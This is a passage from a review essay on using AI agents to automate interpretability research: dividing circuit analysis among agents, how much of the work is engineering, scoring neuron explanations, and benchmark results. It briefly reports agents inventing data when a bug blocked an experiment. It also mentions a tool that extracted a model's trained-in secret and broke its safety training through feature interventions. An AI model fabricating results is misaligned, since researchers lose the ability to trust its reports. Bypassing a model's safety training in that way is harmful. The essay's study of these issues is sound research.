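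Separate agents may also describe the same thing in incompatible ways. One might write "copies the recipient's name", another "attends to the name that appears once" and a third "raises the score of an earlier token". These descriptions could refer to three attention heads with the same function or to three different mechanisms, and an AI that groups them by reading the descriptions can't be sure which.

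A shared vocabulary makes it easier to combine results from many instances. For example, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* runs every feature in a circuit on the same test prompts, uses fixed thresholds to sort the features by how they respond, and merges those with matching labels into "supernodes". The labels are comparable because the measurements are the same for every feature. But fixed categories work badly for anything new. If an agent had been given only the categories "name mover" and "negative name mover", it could have filed head 10.7 under the second and never discovered copy suppression. Cammarata argues against this kind of standardisation and wants researchers to treat each neuron and circuit differently according to its role and depth. That is probably better science, but it makes the tasks less alike and their results harder to combine.

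Another drawback of independent work is that agents don't learn from each other. Tan, Lampert and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that most established methods search for a circuit from scratch for each combination of model and task. They instead trained a single network on many combinations so that it could learn how pathways inside a model tend to interact. This makes the work somewhat less independent but lets knowledge carry over from one combination to another.

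### Testing the whole

Even consistent labels for every component might not predict what the model does, so the assembled circuit should also be tested by ablating everything outside it, as Wang and colleagues did with the Mary-and-John circuit.

Neuronpedia's *fall update* describes two scores that serve a related purpose without a new experiment. Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring models' features, displays attribution graphs, the maps that circuit tracing produces. The replacement score estimates how much of the influence on the answer runs through the features in the graph. The completeness score estimates how much of the input to those features the graph accounts for. An automated set of supernodes for questions about US capitals scored about 0.54 on replacement and 0.83 on completeness. The selected features were fairly well explained, but close to half of the influence on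 the answer bypassed them, which a reader could not tell from the labels alone.

Smaller circuits are easier to assemble. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports explaining behaviours about as complex as the Mary-and-John task with only half a dozen neurons and attention channels (the separate numbers that make up a head's output). The original circuit has more than two dozen heads with 64 channels each, and leaves the neurons unexplained. Six parts form only 15 pairs, so a single agent could test them all. But these circuits come from models trained to have very few connections, and the strongest models aren't trained that way.

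It may also be better not to split a circuit at all. *Circuit Oracle* gives a general-purpose agent the whole attribution graph and lets it ask for details through tools. The agent matched or beat specialised methods that didn't use the graph at finding misleading features in a classifier, uncovering a secret that a model was trained to keep, and breaking a model's safety training by intervening on its features. A single agent can see how the parts connect and doesn't have to reconcile reports from dozens of others. This works for a graph that covers one prompt, but an account of a whole model would be far too large for one agent to read.

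### One mistake, ten thousand times

People who work separately often make different mistakes, and comparing their results exposes some of them. But ten thousand instances of the same model, with the same instructions and tools, are likely to make the same mistake. For example, the auditing tool that looked only at the text before a word would have missed every neuron that predicts the next word, however many agents used it.

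The most damaging mistake is to divide the work into the wrong units. If each of 10,000 agents studies one neuron, but the concept that matters is represented only by a combination of neurons, every study can succeed while the project fails. The same can happen if each agent studies one feature from a bad SAE. Adding instances doesn't help, because none of them is assigned to check whether the units are the right ones.

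A sensible team would start with a pilot. It could have agents study 100 components, then group the results, test the whole circuit, and scale up only if the resulting explanation predicted something. It could also compare neurons with SAE features on the same behaviour. In the example above, a pilot would roughly double the total time, from 11 hours to about 22, if its later steps took as long as the full project's, but it would require only 1% as many component studies.

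### Teams of agents in 2026

*NeuronScope* (2026) splits the work of explaining a single neuron among agents with different roles. Some propose hypotheses, some separate the neuron's mixed meanings, and some refine the explanation after comparing it with the real activations. On three open models, the resulting explanations predicted activations better than explanations written in one pass. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from using several agents, because the single-pass systems also had no chance to revise. One agent with the same feedback might have done as well.

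*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents on whole research projects in parallel for twelve weeks. The people provided hardware, budgets and topics, and were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they set up themselves. Most of the experiments trained or probed open-weight language models with up to 14 billion weights, the same kind of model that interpretability agents use.

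The agents were good at catching errors, at least when they ran the code instead of just reading the paper. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours. The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files, which would be very useful to an agent combining thousands of component studies. But they produced few new ideas. The experiment wasn't designed to compare a large society with a small one, so it can't show whether more agents would have had more ideas. It does suggest that dividing the work helps most with running and checking experiments, and less with deciding that the whole group is studying the wrong thing.

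Work in other fields can also be split well among many AI instances. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a project with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, in which agents worked in parallel on data from millions of brain cells to find leads on diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. A large dataset can provide thousands of separate tasks, as a large neural network can, though biologists still have to test the leads in the laboratory.

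## How much of the work is routine engineering?

To find out what an attention head does, a researcher has to write code that loads the model, records its activations and changes them. The case for early automation depends on much of interpretability research being routine programming like this. AI now does this kind of programming well, but nobody knows how much of a typical project consists of it.

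### What the engineering consists of

For a small model, the code is short. A researcher downloads the weights and attaches "hooks", which are small functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. A hook can save an activation or overwrite it, so ablation, patching and steering are variations on the same few lines. The rest of the program feeds in sentences, compares the outputs and draws a plot. Mistakes can be hard to notice, because a hook that overwrites the activation at the wrong token still runs and returns a number.

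Training a helper network takes more work. An SAE learns by minimising

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_f ‖d_f‖.

The first part measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation h, and the second penalises it for using many features strongly. The number λ sets the balance between them. *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team chose its settings. The compute needed grows with the number of features times the number of training steps, so the team tried many combinations of the two and looked for the lowest loss for each amount of compute. It generally welcomed changes to the training procedure that consistently cut the loss by at least 1%, or that made the procedure simpler and left the loss about the same. An agent could run this kind of search overnight.

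Choosing λ takes more judgement, because losses at different values of λ aren't comparable. In one layer of a small four-layer model, an SAE trained with λ = 2 used about 82 features per token and preserved 96% of the model's predictive performance. With λ = 10, it used about 9 features, which are easier to read, but preserved only 84%. The team chose the values that gave the most useful features for later analysis and warned that a low loss doesn't guarantee useful features.

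Handling data became a big part of the work as models grew. Training SAEs requires activations in random order. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of Anthropic's 2024 post on the engineering challenges of scaling interpretability, the team had to shuffle 100 terabytes of them. Its original program reread the whole dataset for every piece of shuffled output, which eventually took days. The team replaced it with a program that shuffles in several passes and divides each pass among many machines. It also built a system that searched 100 million data points for the examples that most strongly activate each of millions of features, so researchers could look through them.

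Even this work involved decisions that no specification could settle. Strad's *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability* summarises a discussion in which team members said they constantly had to decide whether to write code quickly for a single experiment or carefully for long-term use. They rewrote the shuffling program only once it was clearly delaying experiments.

Goodfire met similar problems when it collected activations from the trillion-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking. To run fast, the software that serves the model batches tokens from unrelated texts together, cuts long texts into chunks and spreads the model over eight GPUs, so the engineers had to write code to trace each activation back to its token. They avoided other problems by copying activations only at points where the GPUs had already combined their partial results. This engineering is difficult, but its results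 are easy to check because each activation's label is either right or wrong. That makes it a better task for a coding agent than choosing λ.

### Experiments are not software

In October 2025, after using agents in its own research for several months, Goodfire described how running experiments differs from developing software. An experiment has to produce a true conclusion rather than a working program. An agent fixing a bug can run the project's tests and keep trying until they pass, but it has no comparable way to check whether an experiment is complete, or whether to accept a negative result or try another approach. Agents were also less prepared for research, because public examples of good software far outnumber those of good experiments, and most benchmarks measured software skills.

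Goodfire's main practical lesson was to give agents a notebook, a program that runs code one block at a time and keeps models and data loaded between blocks. Agents that wrote ordinary scripts often waited several minutes for a model to load, hit a trivial error and had to start again. In a notebook, they could fix just the block that had failed.

With this setup, Goodfire's agent, Scribe, did well on loosely specified tasks. Researchers gave it a genomics model called Evo 2, an SAE and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. Scribe found one that responds to ribosomal RNA, a feature human researchers had already reported in the Evo 2 paper. In another experiment, it located neurons that GPT-2 uses to recite the digits of pi. Agents also benefit from broad knowledge. A machine-learning specialist might see nothing special about the DNA sequences TAA, TAG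 and TGA, but an agent recognises them as the three stop codons, which tell a cell to stop building a protein.

Several agents can usefully work on the same research question by trying different approaches or replicating one another's results, whereas agents writing the same software mostly get in each other's way. Unchecked work also does less harm in research than in software. Related work can continue without an experiment that nobody has reviewed, but it is hard for people to build on a program that no person understands.

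Agents did worse when they needed information that nobody had written down in one place. A developer can often add a feature knowing only the current code, but a researcher also draws on past discussions of strange results and on ideas that colleagues tried and dropped. Goodfire's agents had no lasting memory of either. They were also too optimistic about their findings, and some invented data when a bug blocked the real experiment. As agents ran more of the experiments, people spent more of their time planning, supervising and reviewing.

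Goodfire expected better models to fix many of these faults. In 2026 Balsam, its technology chief, told The Cognitive Revolution that many of the obstacles to faster research had been engineering problems. Coding agents already let the team do in days what used to take months, and Balsam wanted researchers to get the same speedup. During a one-day internal hackathon, a colleague using Silico, the company's research agent, invented a tool for splitting activations into features. But Goodfire's researchers had written the agent's prompts and instructions by hand to improve its research judgement. Balsam also said that even brilliant agents can miss a detail that invalidates the result.

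### The order that researchers expected

In *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, including at least one interpretability researcher. All of them expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Most said that planning is vital but quick, while engineering and debugging take a lot of time.

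They disagreed about how much agents would help. Two predicted that within five years agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working code and experiments, and said this might automate at least half of their own work. Another called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

The two optimists' predictions about what agents would do came true in about two years. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. This is close to the division of labour Owen's interviewees had predicted.

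One interviewee doubted that research would benefit much even if AI could do all the coding. Researchers who write the code for a new experiment see every decision that goes into it, and they need that knowledge to work out why a result looks wrong. If they hand over the coding, they may take longer to interpret the results.

### What faster engineering is worth

Suppose that AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *k* and leaves the rest alone. Then

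speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

This is known as Amdahl's law, and 1/(1 − p) is the special case in which AI does its share instantly.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.0 |

Once coding agents are reasonably fast, the share of the work that is engineering affects the pace of research more than further gains in the agents' speed. If engineering is 70% of the work, making it 20 times faster triples the pace of research, and even instant engineering would add little more. If it is 90%, the same speedup makes research about seven times as fast.

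Nobody has measured well how much of interpretability work is routine engineering. The closest estimates, from other kinds of work, are below 70%. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, uses a 2019 study of 5,928 Microsoft developers, who spent about 44% of their time on coding, testing and other tasks that AI can assist. Making all of those tasks ten times faster would speed up their work by only 1.66 times. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, assumes that AI researchers spent about half their time coding before AI took over much of it, which was roughly the median answer among the people Kwa asked.

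The share of routine engineering must also vary a lot between interpretability projects. Patching GPT-2's attention heads takes little code, while collecting activations from a trillion-weight model is mostly engineering. Counting job titles wouldn't measure the share either, since Strad reports that the work of engineers and scientists on Anthropic's team is closely intertwined.

Better estimates exist for the speed of the coding itself. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. A factor of 20 was therefore generous in January 2026, when the staff did this work, though models have improved since.

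Supervision reduces the gain. If planning for the agents and reviewing their work adds a tenth of the project's original length, the threefold speed-up in the table falls to

1 / (0.3 + 0.035 + 0.1) ≈ 2.3.

On the other hand, the formula assumes that every project needs code and thought in fixed proportions, which may be too pessimistic. When experiments become cheap, a researcher can test ten guesses instead of spending a day deciding which one is best. Kwa uses a standard economic model in which extra code can partly replace other work, and the speed-up becomes

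k^p.

If half the work becomes eight times faster, this gives 2.8, compared with 1.8 from Amdahl's law.

Kwa chose the factor of eight because Anthropic had reported an eightfold rise in the code its engineers ship. If code and thought came in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise means people have either found valuable uses for extra code or produced a lot of code with little value. Kwa thinks both have happened and estimates that coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree.

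Interpretability researchers may find it unusually easy to replace thinking with extra experiments, because so many of their experiments take little time and compute. But someone has to judge the result of each extra experiment.

### What limits research when code is cheap

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa argues that the field should stop funding "implementation capacity", meaning people who mainly carry out well-specified technical work, and instead fund researchers with good judgement, and tools that let them direct many agents. Africa counts training an SAE on a given layer with given settings as implementation work, and in March 2026 expected AI to do nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months.

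Africa's argument is that, in most of the research programmes considered, the hard part was turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, researchers would need to define "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model pretending to share its developers' goals) precisely enough to be confident that a test for it measures the right thing. AI can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa thought a person would still have to choose among them. Africa expected AI to make this step about twice as productive, with no larger change before late 2027. Deciding which research directions matter was expected to be automated last.

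Interpretability tasks differ in how easily AI could automate them. Africa puts interpreting a feature or circuit in an intermediate category, where running many experiments can partly replace human intuition. Deciding whether features are the right thing to study is closer to the work that Africa expects people to keep doing longest.

Africa admits that the evidence for slow progress on judgement is thin. There was no good benchmark for turning worries into precise questions, and the evidence on choosing directions was mostly that nobody had claimed to automate it. Africa also says the forecast could fail if better ways to derive testable predictions from a definition let agents check their own suggestions, or if what people call research taste turns out to be something a machine can find by search.

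The funding advice has another weakness. Many researchers develop judgement by carrying out other people's experiments, so if funders stop paying for this work, the field may later have fewer people who can direct agents. This matters less if AI soon acquires good judgement.

There are signs that AI might also be able to do work that isn't routine. Anthropic showed its models research sessions that stopped just before a person took a wrong turn. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the person 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. Since every session contained a human mistake, the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing the problem, and Anthropic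 said Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose problems. But the share of the company's research and development that Claude "leads" had reached 26% by August 2026, which is hard to explain by faster coding alone.

Balsam expects human judgement to become more valuable as agents improve, because better agents need more skilled people to steer them. Africa had also heard the opposite view, that by the end of 2026 people's research ideas might be no better than AI's, and called it highly speculative. Both sides expect routine engineering to be automated first, but they disagree about whether judgement will follow within a year or two or much later. The timing matters because, as the table shows, a field that is 70% engineering can't go much more than three times as fast without AI judgement.

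Faster engineering helps other computational fields as well as interpretability. Willison (2026) quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher who says he can now find out whether a question is worth pursuing by using just Claude Code and a few days of GPU time. Someone who studies climate models or genetic data can save time in the same way. A laboratory biologist gains less, because cells still take as long to grow. Interpretability would be automated before other computational fields only if engineering made up more of its work, or if AI could also judge explanations.

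## Can an explanation be scored without human judgement?

An AI that labels a million neurons will get many of them wrong, and a person or a program has to find the bad labels. Human grading is expensive and imprecise. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a computer-vision paper, budgeted about $2.20 per neuron-explanation pair for three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, with an expected error of 20–25% in the resulting score. At that price, grading a million labels would cost about $2.2 million. The testability premise therefore depends on whether software can do the grading.

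### Predicting activations from an explanation

Most automatic scores descend from simulation scoring, which OpenAI introduced in its 2023 neuron project. It has four steps:

1. Software runs the model under study over a large body of text and records the neuron's activation on every token.
2. An explainer model reads some of these passages, with the activations, and writes a short explanation.
3. A simulator model reads the explanation and some other passages, without the activations, and predicts the activation on each token.
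4. Software computes the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the score.

If a is the real activation on a token, p the predicted one, and ā and p̄ their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²).

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. For example, we can use five tokens to compare two explanations of a hypothetical neuron that responds to days of the week.

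| | the | Monday | morning | July | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted from "words for dates" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The first explanation scores 60 / √(56 × 66.8) ≈ 0.98. The second scores 39 / √(56 × 66.8) ≈ 0.64, because it wrongly predicts a strong activation on "July". Correlation does not depend on scale, so a simulator that predicted 0, 90, 0, 0 and 50 would also score 0.98.

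The broad explanation loses points only because "July" happens to be in the test. OpenAI scored each explanation on ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed why this is a problem. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" and an explanation that reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is

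1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%,

so an explanation that is half wrong can get a perfect score 99.5% of the time.

### Asking a judge instead

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with simpler tasks for a judge model and compared the resulting scores with human ratings.

| Method | What the scoring model does | Correlation with human ratings |
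|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Decides whether someone has marked the right tokens in a passage | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature anywhere | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage's text, with and without the explanation | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the passage and the explanation are | 0.32 |

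Detection is cheaper than simulation and also stricter in one respect, because the judge sees many passages that don't activate the feature. EleutherAI, the research group where most of the team worked, gave the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It has high recall, because it covers nearly all the activating text, but low precision, because much of the text it covers doesn't activate the feature. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't". Simulation tends to penalise the broad explanation too little. The cheaper methods do the same if the non-activating passages are chosen at random, since few of them contain "stop".

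The choice of activating passages also affects the score. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the strongest examples were concise and specific but missed many weaker activations. Scoring those explanations on only the strongest examples would not detect this problem.

### Changing the component

All these methods test whether an explanation predicts when a component is active, not what the component does. In 2023, OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences.

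Interventions can separate the two. If the neuron produces capitals, ablating it should make them rarer after full stops, and raising its activation should produce them in odd places. Patching in its activation from the middle of a sentence should make a lower-case word more likely. OpenAI tried an automatic version of this idea, described in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and compares the model's outputs. If the outputs change little, the explanation has captured most of what the rest of the network uses from the neuron. Tigges and colleagues' repair test on Qwen neurons works in much the same way.

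Paulo and colleagues score an explanation by its fit with the text that the model writes under steering:

score = average of [log P(explanation given steered text) − log P(explanation given ordinary text)].

A judge model estimates how likely an explanation is. If steering a feature makes the steered model write about reputation, the judge rates the explanation "words about reputation" as much more likely after reading that text. But strong enough steering makes almost any feature look easy to explain, because the steered model starts repeating the same few words. Scores are therefore comparable only between interventions that shift the steered model's predicted probabilities by the same amount.

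This test picks up features that the other methods miss. EleutherAI describes one that activates on prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common, but raises the model's scores for "she", "her" and "herself". In Paulo and colleagues' data, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some apparently meaningless features may need to be explained by their effects. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses both kinds of score. An evaluator writes five texts that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and compares text steered by the feature with text steered by random features.

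### SAEScientist-Bench

In September 2026, Tan and colleagues published a benchmark of 20 tasks covering 17 concepts, from cats and Turkish to tax filing and drug doses. In each task, an agent chooses an SAE feature to match a concept in one of two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Before choosing, the agent can write texts and send up to 64 at a time to a tool, which returns either the most active of the layer's 131,072 features or the activations of features that the agent names.

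The hidden test set for each concept has eight texts that express it, eight near misses (such as English text about Portuguese) and four unrelated texts. The benchmark then computes three measures, each of which has 100 as a reference point:

- Rank is 100 × 2e / (s + e). Here s is the submitted feature's average position among all the features when software sorts them by activation on the concept texts, and e is the same for a feature that human experts chose. A score of 100 means level with the experts.
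- Selectivity is 100 × (2A − 1), where A is the chance that a random concept text activates the feature more than a random text from the other two groups does.
- Steering is 100 × (T − C) / 4. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in the model's replies to 20 ordinary requests. T is the average with steering, and C is the higher of two controls: no steering, and steering in a random direction of equal length.

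The table gives each agent's average over three runs of every task.

| Agent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 | 62.57 |
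| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 | 59.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 | 54.34 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 | 52.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 | 50.27 |

The top three are too close to separate. Good results came more from well-chosen counterexamples than from long searches. On the cat task, Claude Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats, tried it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw that it was detecting the letters "cat", and rejected it. On the Portuguese task, the same model made an elementary mistake. It submitted a feature even though its activation was higher on the English translation of a sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese version (3.81), and steering with that feature produced no Portuguese.

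The overall score can understate how good a feature is. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' feature (88.75 against 85). But its activations were weak, so its average position was about 643, against 13 for the experts' feature. This gave it a rank score of 100 × 26 / 656 ≈ 4, which lowered its overall score for the task to 64.

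The comparison with experts is also somewhat unfair to the agents. The experts' features had passed a check on the texts that the benchmark uses for scoring, texts the agents never saw. More importantly, the agents couldn't steer the model before submitting, so they were choosing features for a property they couldn't measure. If Grok 4.6 had submitted only the best-steering of its three choices for each task, its steering score would have been 46.00 instead of 31.47, closing more than half of the gap to the experts. That figure relies on hindsight, but it suggests that a steering tool would help a lot.

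### Tracking a concept without controlling it

Even the experts' features scored only 57.75 on steering, despite almost perfect selectivity. In the task on property listings, for example, the experts' feature separated listings from other texts perfectly but scored 39 on steering. Another feature, which several agents chose, separated the texts less well (A = 0.917) but scored 90 on steering.

The reason lies in how an SAE works. Each feature has two lists of numbers. The SAE uses one of them, e, to read the feature's strength from the residual stream h, roughly as

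z = max(0, e · h + b),

where b is a constant. Steering adds the other list, d, to the stream. For a small push of strength α, the effect on a token's score is about

α × (g · d),

where g measures how sensitive the token's score is to each number in the stream. A feature can have an e that detects property listings almost perfectly and a d to which the later layers barely respond. A thermometer has the same limitation: it tracks the temperature of a room, but warming the thermometer doesn't heat the room. The later layers may also get the same information from other features, so changing one of them has little effect.

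*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) treats "this feature controls that capability" as a causal claim that needs causal evidence. Steering scores provide some of that evidence, but they measure only whether the concept appears in the output. For example, when Tan and colleagues steered with a feature that GLM-5.2 had chosen for clinical symptoms and asked the model to introduce itself in two sentences, it described itself as a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

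### Do high scores mean good explanations?

Huang and colleagues gave OpenAI's explanations a stricter test in 2023. They took 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 and had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each explanation. They also searched a large body of text for other words that activated each neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also to something in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Part of the shortfall comes from counting every activation above zero, when OpenAI had claimed only to explain the strongest ones.

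The explanations did worse on the causal test. Huang and colleagues chose tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is", then replaced the activations of neurons explained as representing locations with those neurons' activations on a different input. If the neurons carried the location, the answer should have changed to match. On most tasks, neurons with high-scoring explanations did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words did much better, so there were useful neurons that selecting by explanation score had missed.

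Scoring is difficult partly because explanations written in English can be vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contained the phrase "related to". Given the explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items", one judge might count pasta and another might not, so the score would depend on which judge the researcher used.

A correct explanation can also be uninteresting. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compared explanation scores for trained and random versions of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. The gap in scores was smaller in larger models. The high scores for random networks needn't be mistakes. If a feature of a random network responds to the word "bank", then "the word 'bank'" is an accurate explanation, but it doesn't describe anything the network learned.

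To tell the two kinds of network apart, the same study measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σ q log₂ q,

where q is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. A feature that responds to one word has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has H = 3. In trained models, H rose in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract concepts. In random ones it stayed low. It was also high in a control that fed the model pure noise, so a high H is a good sign only for a feature whose explanation also predicts its activations.

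Scores are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing the body of text, the random draw of passages, the explainer model or the wording of the explanation. Together, these choices affected scores far more than the type of SAE did, although researchers often use the scores to compare SAEs. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features, and called 0.75 or more good. Simulation scores had a reliability of about zero when the passages were redrawn. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance.

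Detection was the most stable method overall, but its reliability across draws was still only 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on the larger Apertus-8B. Averaging over several draws would help. If one draw has reliability ρ, the average of k draws has

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

so reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws for the first model and 40 for the second. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even though it had agreed best with people in Paulo and colleagues' comparison. One explanation is that fuzzing's agreement with people came from a single pipeline and a small set of features.

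A simpler reason to distrust fuzzing scores is that counting the marks can reveal which passages are marked correctly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia. The software that built the runs put an average of 3.6 marks on the wrongly marked passages and 1.9 on the correctly marked ones. A program that was given the number of marks on the wrong passages, and only counted marks, reached an accuracy of 0.969 without access to any explanation, compared with 0.838 for the language models that judged the explanations. On 500 new features, a version that wasn't given the number still reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

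Other scoring methods contain similar clues that help predict activations without an explanation. In 91% of Neuronpedia's activating examples, the strongest activation falls on the middle token, so always predicting the middle token gives a correlation of 0.73. In OpenAI's data, the five passages with the strongest activations come first. A program that used only this order scored 0.227 on 400 neurons, higher than the 0.160 GPT-4 scored when given the explanations.

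Chen found little sign that the language models exploited these clues, and didn't show that any published ranking of SAEs is wrong. But a high score isn't good evidence for an explanation if a program can get the same score without one. Chen therefore proposes that a feature's real explanation should have to score higher than the best program that works without explanations, and that an explanation borrowed from another feature should not. When Chen cut passages at random points to remove the clue about position, one commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it used the right explanations and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. The explanations contained real information, though much less than the usual scores suggest. An agent can run both checks on its own work with little more computation than scoring twice.

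### When interventions mislead

Interventions avoid these clues, but they can mislead by putting a model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a model keeps two internal numbers, x and y, which are both 1 when the user asks a question and both 0 otherwise. The model uses only y to decide whether to answer. A later neuron computes max(0, x − y), which is normally always zero. By accident of training, activating this neuron makes the model more likely to answer. If a researcher sets x to 1 and leaves y at 0, the neuron activates and the model answers. The researcher then wrongly concludes that the model normally uses x.

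Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that they distinguished harmless shifts, which later layers ignore, from "pernicious" ones, which open a hidden pathway that gives the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses. The size of a shift alone therefore doesn't determine whether it is harmless, because later layers may ignore a large shift but be sensitive to the direction of a small one, which can then mislead.

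Steering is especially prone to this because the pushes are large. In SAEScientist-Bench, when agents had chosen features other than the experts', 21% to 32% of the replies were broken or badly repetitive. The random-direction control gives some protection. Random pushes of the same length never produced the target concept, so general disruption can't explain the successes.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used a more careful version of this check on Gemma 3. The patched activations kept nearly the same direction and length as natural ones. Patching one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence. Patching the next position moved the activations by a similar amount but restored none of it. If general disruption had caused the effect, it should have appeared at both positions.

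An agent could run these controls automatically, but they don't rule out a hidden pathway that responds to one particular small change. Grant and colleagues modified a training method to keep altered activations closer to natural ones, which makes such pathways less likely to matter. A detector for the remaining cases is hard to test because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out, nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

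## Can the findings of an interpretability agent be checked?

Suppose an agent reports that 12 attention heads carry out a task in three steps. Simulation and intervention scores can test its description of each head, but somebody still has to check that the agent ran the experiments it reports, that the results support the three steps, and that the account holds for sentences the agent never tried.

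### Comparing agents with published studies

One obvious test is to give an agent a problem that people have already solved and compare the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* runs this test on six published circuit analyses. They cover the Mary-and-John task in two models, and other tasks such as completing acronyms and tracking which object is in which box. The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and has four tools: the logit lens, patching, attention patterns, and a tool that lists the position of each token. It made 6,382 tool calls.

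GPT-5 judged each of the agent's descriptions by picking the published description that fitted it best. The agent got credit if that was the description of the group where the human researchers had placed the component. By this measure the agent looked competitive with the experts, though it rarely matched them completely.

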